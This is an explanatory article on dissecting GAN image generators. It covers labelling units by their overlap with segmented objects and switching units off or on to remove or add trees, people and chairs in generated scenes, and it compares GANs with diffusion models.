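# Dissecting generative adversarial networks by switching units off and on and rewriting their weights

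## How a GAN generator turns random numbers into an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model in which two neural networks compete during training. After training, one of them, the generator, can turn a list of random numbers into a new image that resembles the photographs in a given collection. Some of the numbers it computes while making an image correspond to objects such as trees or doors, even though nobody specifies what these objects are during training. Since 2018, researchers have labelled these numbers, forced them to zero or to high values, and rewritten generators' weights to see how the images change. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) began this work with generators of churches, living rooms, kitchens and other scenes.

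### The contest between generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G receives a latent vector z, which is simply a list of random numbers, and outputs an image G(z). The second network, the discriminator D, receives an image that is either a training photograph or one of G's products, and outputs an estimate of the probability that it is a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police. Both networks train on one formula:

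min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x stands for a training photograph and E for an average. The first term is high when D scores photographs near 1, and the second is high when D scores generated images near 0. Training alternates between a small change to D's weights that raises the sum and a small change to G's weights that lowers it. Because D is differentiable, calculus can be used to find how its score would respond to a slight change in each pixel of a generated image, and from there to a slight change in each of G's weights. G never receives a photograph as input, and its weights are adjusted using only this information from D.

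For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) is how often an image like x occurs among the photographs and p_g(x) is how often the generator produces one. If the two frequencies are equal for every image, the output is always 1/2, and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that equal frequencies are the only optimum, assuming networks of unlimited capacity.

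In practice, training can diverge, or the generator can end up producing only a narrow range of images, a failure known as mode collapse. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, measured mode collapse on an artificial dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. A small GAN with the classic loss, kept stable by two extra penalty terms, produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds. With a modified loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, it produced all 1,000.

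Engineers usually discard the discriminator after training. Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator because it must contain everything needed to produce a convincing scene, while a discriminator needs only whatever separates real images from fake ones.

### Layers, featuremaps, locations and units

Most of the early experiments use the Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues developed at the chip company Nvidia and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Training starts with images of 4×4 pixels. The engineers then add layers to both networks, doubling the resolution each time, so that the generator learns the broad arrangement of a scene before its details.

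The version discussed here makes images of 256×256 pixels. It has 15 layers, each of which computes a new block of numbers from the previous layer's block. The first layer spreads the latent vector of 512 numbers over a 4×4 grid. Later layers work on grids of 8×8, 16×16 and so on up to 256×256, and the last layer turns the result into red, green and blue values.

The output of a layer is a featuremap. It is a grid, but each point of the grid (a location) holds many numbers instead of one, and each of these numbers belongs to a different channel. One channel, taken over the whole grid, is a unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give the sizes for the two layers that come up most often:

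| Layer | Grid | Units | Image area per location |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer4 | 8×8 | 512 | about 32×32 pixels |
| layer5 | 16×16 | 512 | about 16×16 pixels |

At layer4, the whole scene is represented by 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers. The last column of the table comes from simple division, but the boundaries are not sharp in practice. Later layers mix neighbouring locations, so a change at one location of layer4 can affect pixels well outside its own 32×32 block.

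A typical layer in the middle of the network computes a unit's value at one location as a weighted sum of the numbers at that location and its eight neighbours in the previous feature map. The sum covers all 512 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs, each with its own learned weight. The layer then leaves positive results unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. It also rescales the numbers at each location to a standard overall magnitude, a step Karras and colleagues added to stop the values from escalating during training. Where the grid has to double, the network copies every number into a 2×2 block before computing the weighted sums.

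A unit uses the same 4,608 weights at every location, so a unit related to trees is related to them on the left of the picture as much as on the right. This is why it makes sense to give a unit a single label, and why an experimenter can take a unit's usual value and impose it elsewhere on the grid.

### Cutting the generator in two

Bau and colleagues describe their experiments with a simple piece of notation. Pick a layer and call its featuremap r. The layers up to that point form a function h, and the layers after it form a function f:

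r = h(z), x = f(r), and so x = f(h(z)) = G(z)

With the cut at layer4, h covers the first four layers and f the other eleven. In a Progressive GAN, f receives only r, so r must already contain, in some form, information about everything that will be visible in the picture, including every tree. Bau and colleagues wanted to know how r holds that information. It could be spread across all 512 units, or there could be a small set of units, U, such that the trees in some part of the picture depend mainly on the values of U there and hardly at all on the other units.

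The cut also makes experiments easy to run. Researchers can compute r as usual, overwrite some of its values, and pass the altered featuremap through f. The weights stay the same, so any difference between the original and altered images comes from the overwritten values.

### Why a unit in a generator is not a detector

Image classifiers also have layers and units, and researchers were labelling those units before they turned to GANs. A classifier takes an image as input, so a unit that becomes active on photographs of airplanes is responding to something in the image and can reasonably be called an airplane detector.

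In a generator, units become active before there is a picture. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit in a kitchen generator that is active wherever lamp shades appear. This unit is one step in the computation that produces the picture, so it cannot be detecting lamp shades.

The unit may help produce the lamp shade, or it may only accompany other units that do. Researchers label units by matching them to objects in finished images, but this can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, they have to change the unit and see what happens to the image.

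### How StyleGAN2 differs

Many later experiments use StyleGAN2, which *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) presented as the successor to an earlier Nvidia design. Only a separate mapping network receives the latent vector z, which it converts into a second vector, w. The image-making layers start from the same constant 4×4 input for every picture, and w adjusts how they process it.

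Each layer has a learned linear formula that converts w into one number per channel. Each of these numbers is called a style channel, and the layer multiplies the entire corresponding channel by it before computing its weighted sums. Because a style can amplify a channel tenfold or more, the layer then divides its weights by their combined size to keep the next layer's inputs in the usual range. Random noise added at each layer varies the fine detail.

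Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted the styles in a StyleGAN2 that makes 1024×1024-pixel images. The network expands the 512 numbers of the vector w into 9,088 style channels. Of these, 6,048 act on featuremaps and 3,040 act on the side branches that convert featuremaps into colours.

StyleGAN2 therefore differs from the Progressive GAN in two ways. First, a style channel turns a channel up or down over the entire image, whereas an experimenter can overwrite a unit at one point of the grid alone. Some style channels still affect only hair or only a bed, which makes them useful for editing. Second, StyleGAN2 splits less cleanly into two parts, because the later layers receive their own styles and noise in addition to r, so the featuremap at the cut no longer determines the image by itself.

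### The photographs and the measuring tools

The training photographs for most of the scene generators come from LSUN, a dataset that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) assembled from image searches. It has around a million images for each of 10 scene categories, such as kitchens and church exteriors, and 20 object categories. People labelled small samples, a classifier sorted the clear cases, and the doubtful ones went into another round. The labels give only the category of the whole image, without marking where objects such as doors are. Karras and colleagues trained a separate Progressive GAN for each category, in most cases on 100,000 images, so the church generator learned only from church photographs.

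To locate the trees in a generated picture, researchers use a segmentation network, a separately trained model that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. This saves people from labelling thousands of images by hand, but the network makes mistakes. The network used in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues can recognise 335 classes of object. On average, the overlap between the region it labels as an object and the correct region is 23.4% of the area the two cover together. Any count of tree pixels in these experiments includes such errors.

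The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* by Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. It uses a standard image classifier to convert both groups of images into features, then measures how far apart the groups lie, so a lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rises steadily with added noise, blur or black rectangles. However, Karras and colleagues showed that generators with the same FID can differ plainly in image quality. They suspected that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape.

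FID describes groups of images, so individual images are compared with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. A lower score means they look more alike. LPIPS is well suited to checking whether an edit has changed parts of an image that it should have left alone.

### GANs and diffusion models today

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images. To make an image, it starts with noise and removes that noise in one or more steps.

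Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the main way to generate high-quality images because their training is stable, they cover the variety of the data without severe mode collapse, and they are easy to steer with inputs such as text (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). They are slower, however. A GAN needs a single pass through its network, while the original diffusion design took 1,000 steps and standard samplers still take tens. GANs can also be smaller. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) cite a GAN with 9.4 million weights, and diffusion models need three to twelve times as many to match its FID on a benchmark of tiny images.

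The gap in quality between GANs and diffusion models has narrowed. Quality is usually measured by FID on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, at 256×256 pixels. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reached 2.18 with one pass through the network, and *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) lowered this to 1.56. The best diffusion model in the latter paper's comparison has a better score of 1.13, but it runs its network 500 times per image. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), which uses a different training principle from GANs, also reports a better score than they do, 1.29, in one pass.

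These new GANs use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and generate a compressed code that another network decodes into pixels, so they differ from Progressive GANs in more than size. What researchers learned about the units of the older generators may or may not hold for them.

Discriminators are also used to train diffusion models. Mao and colleagues describe methods that train a fast diffusion model to imitate a slow one, with a discriminator comparing the fast model's images with real images or with the slow model's. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) takes already trained diffusion models and trains them further, adding a GAN loss to the usual one.

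## Matching units to objects in scene generators

Dissection labels a unit, for example as "tree", by comparing where the unit is active with where trees appear in the finished picture. Researchers developed the method in 2017 for image classifiers, using photographs in which people had marked the objects by hand. For generated pictures, a segmentation network marks the objects instead, as Bau, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, the web page for their 2020 study.

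### Scoring one unit against one object

Suppose researchers want to know whether a unit in layer4 of the church generator matches trees. They run the generator and keep both the image and the unit's 8×8 grid of values. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image, 256×256, filling in the new points with values between those of their neighbours. Then they choose a threshold. The pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold make up the unit region, and the pixels that the segmentation network labels as tree make up the tree region. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

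IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

If the unit region has 400 pixels, the tree region has 500 and they share 300, then together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, and the IoU is 300/600 = 0.5. The IoU is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that share no pixels.

Bau and colleagues, in *GAN Dissection*, calculate the score over about 1,000 images at once. For a unit u and an object class c, the formula is:

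IoU(u, c) = E[ |(r↑ > t) ∧ s(x)| ] / E[ |(r↑ > t) ∨ s(x)| ]

Here r↑ is the unit's enlarged map, t is the threshold and s(x) is the region where the segmentation network finds class c in image x. The symbol ∧ means "both", ∨ means "at least one", the vertical bars count pixels, and E is the average over random latent vectors. Because the averaging comes before the division, a unit that is active in an image without trees gets a lower score, since those pixels increase the denominator.

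The researchers repeat this for every class and label the unit with the class that scores highest. Even a unit that responded to every tree and nothing else would score well below 1, because each location in layer4 covers about 32×32 pixels, which is too coarse to match the outline of a branch.

The list of possible labels in *GAN Dissection* has 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. It also includes the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as separate "parts", and these halves account for many of the part labels. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the same work, lists 13 kinds of part for layer4 of the church generator. Eleven are halves, such as the top of a building or the left of the sky, and the other two are domes and clouds.

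### Two rules for the threshold

Lowering the threshold enlarges the unit's region, so the IoU depends on the threshold. The two main papers choose it differently.

*GAN Dissection* sets a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class. It chooses the threshold with the highest information quality ratio, which is the mutual information of the two regions divided by their joint entropy. Joint entropy measures the uncertainty about whether a random pixel belongs to each region. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether the pixel is in one region reduces the uncertainty about whether it is in the other. If the example above came from an image of 1,000 pixels, the joint entropy would be 1.85 bits and the mutual information 0.12 bits, giving a ratio of about 0.07. The researchers choose the thresholds on a separate set of images from those on which they measure the IoU.

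A unit counts as matching a class if its IoU is above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that are in both regions or in neither. Each condition excludes some units that the other would accept. If walls fill 40% of the pixels, a unit that is active everywhere has an IoU and a pixel accuracy of 0.40 with walls, so it meets the first condition but fails the second. A unit that is never active has a pixel accuracy close to 1 for a rare class, but its IoU is zero.

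In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues use a simpler rule. Each unit has one threshold for all classes, set so that 1% of the unit's values over all images and positions lie above it. A match requires an IoU above 0.04.

This rule limits the possible scores. The unit region always covers about 1% of all pixels, so its overlap with an object can't exceed that. For an object that fills 10% of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. An object that fills more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach 0.04. An IoU of 0.10 may be a poor match in *GAN Dissection* but a nearly perfect one in the 2020 study, so the two papers' scores and counts can't be compared directly.

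### Tables, sofas and domes

One of the clearest matches in *GAN Dissection* is unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator, which has an IoU of 0.34 with tables. The tables it matches differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues found nothing obvious that these regions had in common except that they were tables. This variety matters because a unit could also score well by following a simpler pattern, such as a brown patch in the lower half of the image.

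Of the 512 units in the same layer as the table unit, 31 match tables or parts of tables. In layer4 of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas. On the project page of *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues give examples of single units in layer4 of the church generator that match trees (unit 365), domes (43), grass (14) and towers (276), but other units match these objects too.

*On the Units of GANs* reports an IoU of only 0.07 for the dome unit, just above the cut-off. Domes are rare in church pictures, so even a little stray activity elsewhere can cover more pixels than the overlap between the unit and a dome. A low IoU can result from an object being small or rare, as well as from a unit being poorly related to it.

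The labels vary with the training photographs. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while the conference-room generator has units for seats, people's heads and people's bodies. The labels come from the segmentation network's list of categories, so dissection can only find categories on that list.

### Which layers contain object units

Objects are most common among the units of the middle layers. *On the Units of GANs* gives these counts for the living-room generator:

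| Layer | Units | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | Share that match anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| layer4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| layer7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| layer10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Layer1 is only one step from the latent vector, and its two matching units both correspond to the top of the ceiling. Bau and colleagues describe the units from layer10 onwards as matching materials, edges and colours. The table only partly supports this. Materials make up a larger share of layer10 than of layer4, but more layer10 units match objects than materials. Some of these object labels may come from colour or brightness alone, since a unit that is active in bright areas will often overlap with windows.

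The number of matching units falls after layer4 partly because the later layers are smaller. Layer7 has half as many units as layer4, and the share that match a label is almost the same. But the variety of labels also shrinks, from 41 in layer4 to 34 in layer7 and 15 in layer10.

The 2020 study found a similar peak at layer5 of a kitchen generator. In that layer, 67 of the 512 units match a label: 19 match objects, 41 match parts, six match colours and one matches a material. This is far below the 245 in layer4 of the living-room generator, but the scenes, label lists and thresholds all differ. The 1% rule makes large surfaces such as floors and walls hard to match, which may explain some of the gap.

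Bau and colleagues also dissected an image classifier with the same thresholds, and the largest number of object classes appeared in the last convolutional layer, close to the output. Objects appear late in a classifier because it turns pixels into a category. A generator has to turn random numbers into an arrangement of objects and then into pixels, which fits with objects being most visible in its middle layers.

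### How training changes the counts

*GAN Dissection* compares three versions of the Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms. The first is a basic version. The second gives the discriminator statistics about how much the images in a batch vary, which makes it easier to catch a generator whose images are too much alike. The third keeps this change and adds pixelwise normalization, the step that rescales the numbers at each location to a standard magnitude. *On the Units of GANs* gives the counts for layer4:

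| Version | Matching units | Kinds of label | Image statistics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 167 | 24 | 7.60 |
| With batch statistics | 189 | 34 | 6.48 |
| With pixelwise normalization as well | 226 | 33 | 4.01 |

The last column is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones (lower is better). Batch statistics raised the number of kinds of label by more than 40%. The increase came entirely from parts, while the number of units matching whole objects fell from 74 to 55. Pixelwise normalization raised the number of matching units by 19% but did not increase their variety.

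Better images went with more matching units in all three cases, but three models are too few to establish a general rule. A single bedroom generator, which Bau and colleagues dissected at several points during its training, provides some further support. The number of matching units, the number of object classes and the average IoU all rose as training went on.

### Checking the labels against people

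The labels depend on the segmentation network, so Bau and colleagues paid people to label the same units, all 512 in layer4 of a living-room generator. The workers looked at the images in which a unit was most active, with the active areas highlighted, and described those areas in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, 3,728 in total.

For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Dissection gave a confident label (an IoU above 0.05) to 154 of these units. In 104 cases the label matched the word people had used, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, workers judged whether the labels were accurate, and a majority of them accepted each of 149 of the 154 automatic labels, or about 97%.

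This is a good result, but the check left out units that people didn't describe with a common word. In the table above, 245 units in layer4 of the living-room generator have a label. If the check used the same model, the 97% doesn't apply to around 90 of those labels.

The five labels were rejected because people saw only the 20 images in which each unit was most active, while dissection used 1,000. For one unit, the top images mostly highlighted sofas, so people called it a sofa unit. Over the larger sample it was active mostly on ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling". Neither label is clearly wrong, since the unit is related to sofas when its values are extreme and to ceilings the rest of the time.

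For the other 47 of the 201 units, people agreed on a word but dissection found no confident label. Some of these units match things the segmentation network has no class for. Unit 11, for example, is active on letterboxing, the white bars along the top and bottom of some pictures. The count of matching units therefore leaves out some units that people find easy to interpret.

Distorted pictures cause the opposite problem. The segmentation network learned from real photographs, and it makes more mistakes on images that look unlike them. Bau and colleagues saw this in a bedroom generator trained with WGAN-GP, an earlier GAN method that produces less realistic pictures. Some units received labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building", which make little sense in a bedroom. When the researchers used a limit on FID to leave out units that were most active on unrealistic images, many of the odd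 labels disappeared. Comparisons between good and bad generators need this kind of filter, because without it the bad one may seem to represent more kinds of objects than it does.

### A window unit that some windows don't need

A high IoU shows that a unit and an object tend to appear in the same places, but not that the object always comes with the unit. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested this with a unit that matches parts of windows, unit 314 in layer5 of the kitchen generator. They generated 800 images with windows covering more than 5% of the picture and 800 without such windows, and compared the unit's highest value in each image.

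Unit 314's peak activation was clearly higher when there was a large window. Predicting a large window whenever the peak exceeded 8.03 was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. But the generator also drew many large windows while unit 314 stayed inactive, so other units must be able to produce windows without it.

Giving each unit one label has limits. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) calls the idea that one neuron represents one concept "simplistic". He starts with it because it is easy to test, and notes that most neuroscientists now think brains spread a concept over many neurons. The 65 sofa units and the windows without unit 314 suggest that generators also spread objects over several units. Later researchers read object outlines from many units together and got much finer results than any single unit gives. Researchers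 have to switch a labelled unit off to find out whether it helps to draw its object.

### Objects that the generator leaves out

Dissection uses only pictures made by the generator. If no unit matches people, for example, the generator might draw people using many units at once, or it might rarely draw them. Even if a unit matches an object, that doesn't show that the generator draws the object as often as it should.

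Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing objects by comparing generated images with the training photographs. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 images of each kind and counted the pixels of every object class. The Progressive GAN for churches produced too few people, cars and fences, the one for bedrooms too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and the one for kitchens too few chairs. The living-room generator left out some furniture, including coffee tables. Yet *On the Units of GANs* lists units matching chairs in the kitchen generator and coffee tables in the living-room generator, so an object can have its own units and still be underrepresented in the generated images.

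The researchers summarised the differences in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts of each class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t describe how the counts vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is the same as for FID, but it uses these pixel counts instead of a classifier's features, so researchers can trace a bad score to particular objects.

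For bedrooms, WGAN-GP scored 428.4, the Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, 22.6. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, which shows roughly how low a perfect generator could score. StyleGAN drew about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

In these counts, people would also seem to be missing if a generator drew them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing the missing objects and tried to make the generator reproduce them.

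Searching for a latent vector z that reproduces a given photograph works for small generators, but it failed for the 15-layer Progressive GAN. The researchers instead split the generator into early layers h and later layers f, as in dissection, and searched for a featuremap r such that f(r) looks like the photograph. The generator's output is always f applied to some featuremap, so the whole generator can't generate a person if f can't.

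The search begins with a network that looks at the photograph and estimates its latent vector. It then makes small changes δ to the output of each early layer, and minimises:

difference between f(r) and the photograph + Σ ‖δ‖²

The second term keeps r close to featuremaps that the early layers could produce. The researchers tested the method on 100 images that the generator had made, for which a perfect answer exists. The reconstructions were almost exact, with correlations above 99%.

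When the generators reconstructed real photographs, they left out objects such as a large person standing in front of a church and the parallel lines of a fence. They drew the scene as if the object had never been there, rather than blurring or distorting it as Bau and colleagues had expected. In other cases they substituted something familiar. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator drew something like a bed with a white sheet.

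This is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the objects are missing rather than badly drawn. The argument about f holds for every possible featuremap, but the search covers only those near its starting point, so it could have missed one that produces the person. The accuracy test also used generated images, for which the starting estimate is probably better than for photographs.

It is also unclear why a generator leaves out some objects and keeps others. Rarity does not fully explain it, since people are among the objects left out even though they appear more often than fountains in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that generators omit classes that are too hard to draw, but they do not say what makes a class hard.

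## Removing trees, people and chairs by switching units off

A high IoU with trees doesn't show whether a unit helps generate them or is only active alongside units that do. To find out, researchers change the unit's value and check whether the trees change.

An object tends to depend on several units, so in *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues force sets of units off or on and measure what happens to the object.

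### Measuring the effect of a set of units

The method divides the featuremap r into two parts. One part holds the values of a set of units U at a set of locations P, and the other holds everything else. The later layers f can then produce three images from one latent vector:

original image: x = f(r at U and P, the rest of r)

ablated image: x_a = f(0, the rest of r)

inserted image: x_i = f(k, the rest of r)

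Ablation replaces the chosen values with zeros. Insertion replaces them with k, a list of fixed high values, one for each unit, that are typical of places where the generator draws the object. The average causal effect (ACE) of the set U on an object class c is the difference between the two altered images:

ACE(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c(x) is the share of the pixels at P that the segmentation network labels as c, and E is the average over random latent vectors and locations. To compare common objects with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divide the result by E[s_c(x)], the share the object covers in unaltered images.

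Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the pixels in generated church pictures, 14% with a set of units forced on, and 5% with the same units forced off. The normalized effect is (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9. Without dividing by the normal coverage, rare objects would always seem hard to control. If doors cover 1% of the pixels, removing every door lowers their average coverage by only one percentage point.

The ACE doesn't separate the effect of adding trees from the effect of removing them. In this example, insertion contributes (14 − 10)/10 = 0.4 and ablation (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. A set of units that raised the tree cover to 19% when switched on and removed nothing when switched off would also score 0.9. Ablation can contribute at most 1, if it removes every tree, but insertion could contribute up to 9 by filling the whole picture with trees. For the removal experiments, Bau and colleagues report only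 the share of the object's pixels that disappears.

### Searching for the best 20 units

Layer4 has 512 units, which form about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, too many to test. Testing the units one at a time would be quick, but it would miss units that have a visible effect only in combination.

Bau and colleagues instead let each unit be partly forced. They give every unit u a number α_u between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the unit alone and 1 forces it completely. The altered values at the chosen locations are:

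partial ablation: (1 − α_u) × r_u

partial insertion: α_u × k_u + (1 − α_u) × r_u

For a unit with value 6, k = 10 and α = 0.25, partial ablation lowers the value to 4.5 and partial insertion raises it to 7. Because α can change by tiny amounts, the researchers can use gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. At each step they take some random images and locations, calculate how a slight change in each α would alter the ACE, and adjust all 512 α values together. They reset any α below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

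Maximizing the ACE alone would give a useless answer, since forcing all 512 units to their k values is a very effective way of producing the object. The search therefore minimizes:

−ACE(α → c) + λ‖α‖

‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared α values. It is about 4.5 if 20 units have an α of 1 and the rest have an α of 0, and about 22.6 if all 512 units have an α of 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large sets of units.

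The search starts each unit's α at its IoU with the class from the dissection results, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.20 and another has 0.05, their α values start at 1 and 0.25.

Most locations are uninformative when the object is rare. For example, no choice of units will produce a door in the sky. Half of the locations in each step therefore already contain the object, so the search can test whether ablation removes it. The other half don't contain it, but would if every unit there were set to its k value. Bau and colleagues use this selection only for the search. They measure the final effect by ablating units over the entire image and inserting them at random locations.

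The penalty shrinks the α values but does not force any to be exactly zero. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 highest values and set the rest to zero. They use 20 for every class and generator so that the results are comparable, which matters when some objects turn out to be harder to remove than others.

### Choosing units by effect or by overlap

A simpler method is to take the 20 units with the highest IoU, but this may include units that are active where trees appear without helping to draw them. It may also miss units that do help to draw trees but have a low IoU because they are active elsewhere too.

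*GAN Dissection* compares the two methods on the church generator's trees by switching off larger and larger sets of units. When the units are ranked by α, the trees shrink further as the sets grow, while the buildings remain. The search should do better here because it optimizes the effect that the comparison measures. The two methods probably choose some of the same units, though, because the search starts from the IoU scores.

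Ranking units by IoU also has the advantage of using only unaltered images. The search relies on the segmentation network's labels for altered images, so it could favour changes that make the network miss trees over changes that remove them. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dropped the search and chose all their generator units by IoU.

### Trees, and the walls behind them

In that study's main test, Bau and colleagues set 20 units in layer4 of the church generator to zero, choosing those with the highest tree IoU. Across 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The trees became fewer and smaller, but the buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before.

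This is good evidence that the units help to draw trees. If their activity had only correlated with the presence of trees, switching them off would have made no difference. But 46.7% of the tree pixels remained, so the generator uses more than these 20 units to draw trees.

In the same study, zeroing 20 units removed nearly all of an image classifier's ability to recognize ski resorts, while zeroing 20 tree units in the generator removed about half of the trees. The classifier sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the researchers zeroed the 20 units in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for ski resorts. Its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Zeroing the other 492 units and keeping these 20 lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. The comparison with the generator is loose, because the researchers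 chose the classifier's units by their effect on accuracy and not by IoU.

When a tree in front of a church disappeared, the generator drew the parts of the building that the tree had covered, including walls and windows. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator computes more than it needs for the visible picture. They say the featuremap contains a description of the building behind the tree, and the details appear once the tree is gone.

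Another possible explanation is that the later layers make up the wall after the ablation, and it wasn't in the featuremap all along. These layers have learned to turn almost any featuremap into a plausible church. When the tree units are at zero and the neighbouring locations describe a building, the most plausible way to fill the gap is with more building. A generated scene has no real wall to compare with the revealed one, so we can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right. It would help to train a small network to predict the revealed wall from the original featuremap, using only the locations under the tree. If it could predict details such as the position of a window, the information must have been there before the tree was removed.

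### People vanish from conference rooms, but chairs only shrink

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five kinds of object in a conference-room generator, then switched each set off in 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser, but rarely vanished.

How easily windows can be removed depends on the room. The researchers ablated 20 window units in generators of five kinds of scene, searching for the units separately for each kind. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs are from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

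Bau and colleagues suggest that how hard an object is to remove depends on how optional it is in the scenes the generator has learned to draw. Chairs are almost essential to a conference room, so the generator always draws them. They add that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, and that the GAN seems to have learned to include them.

The idea makes sense given how GANs train. If every photograph of a conference room contains chairs, the discriminator can easily recognize a picture without chairs as fake. The generator then never needs to represent the absence of chairs, and its later layers may draw chairs based on other cues, such as the shape of the room or a long table. People appear in some photographs but not others, so something in the featuremap has to determine whether to draw them.

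If this is right, objects that appear in more of the training photographs should be harder to remove. The remark about building codes doesn't test this, because a photograph of a bedroom can easily leave out the window that the codes require. If many of the bedroom photographs show no window, then windows were optional in the training data, and the explanation fails for the bedroom. Counting windows in the training photographs of all five scenes would be a simple check, though five scenes is a small sample.

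### More units than the experiment switches off

The chairs may also survive because more than 20 units help to draw them. *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues' short version of the work, says the result shows that "not every object has a simple causal encoding". That fits this explanation at least as well as the one about choice.

Dissection gives some reason to expect this. If the conference-room generator has as many units matching chairs as the living-room generator has matching sofas, which is 65, switching off 20 would leave most of the chair units on.

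The two explanations could both be true, since a generator that draws chairs in every picture may well devote more units to them. Ablating 40, 80 or 160 chair units could help tell them apart. If the chairs are spread over many units, they should eventually disappear while the rest of the room stays intact. If the later layers add chairs to anything that looks like a conference room, the chairs should persist until the image stops looking like one. *GAN Dissection* shows the effect of ablating larger and larger sets of tree units, but its comparison of conference-room objects uses 20 units for each object.

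### Mistakes in counting what is left

The counts of remaining pixels come from the segmentation network, which is far from perfect even on ordinary pictures. If it made the same mistakes before and after an ablation, they would largely cancel out. For example, a network that always misses 30% of the chair pixels would still measure the right percentage reduction.

Ablation can produce things that were absent from the segmentation network's training data, such as half a chair, and the network may mislabel them. Suppose chairs actually shrink from 10% of the picture to 8%, a reduction of 20%. If the network detects 70% of the chair pixels before the ablation but only 50% afterwards, the measured chair area falls from 7% of the picture to 4%, an apparent reduction of 43%. The network could also understate the reduction by labelling a smudge beside a table as a chair because chairs are usually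 there.

Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the main contrast, because the example pictures also show the people gone and the chairs still there. The exact percentages are less certain. When a painting replaces a window, the network counts the window as removed, even though a bright rectangle still hangs on the wall. People could check the percentages by marking the objects in a few hundred altered images.

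### Whether zero means "off"

All of these experiments treat zero as "off". That is natural in networks whose units can't go below zero and output zero most of the time. The units of a Progressive GAN can also take negative values, so zero is just one value within their range.

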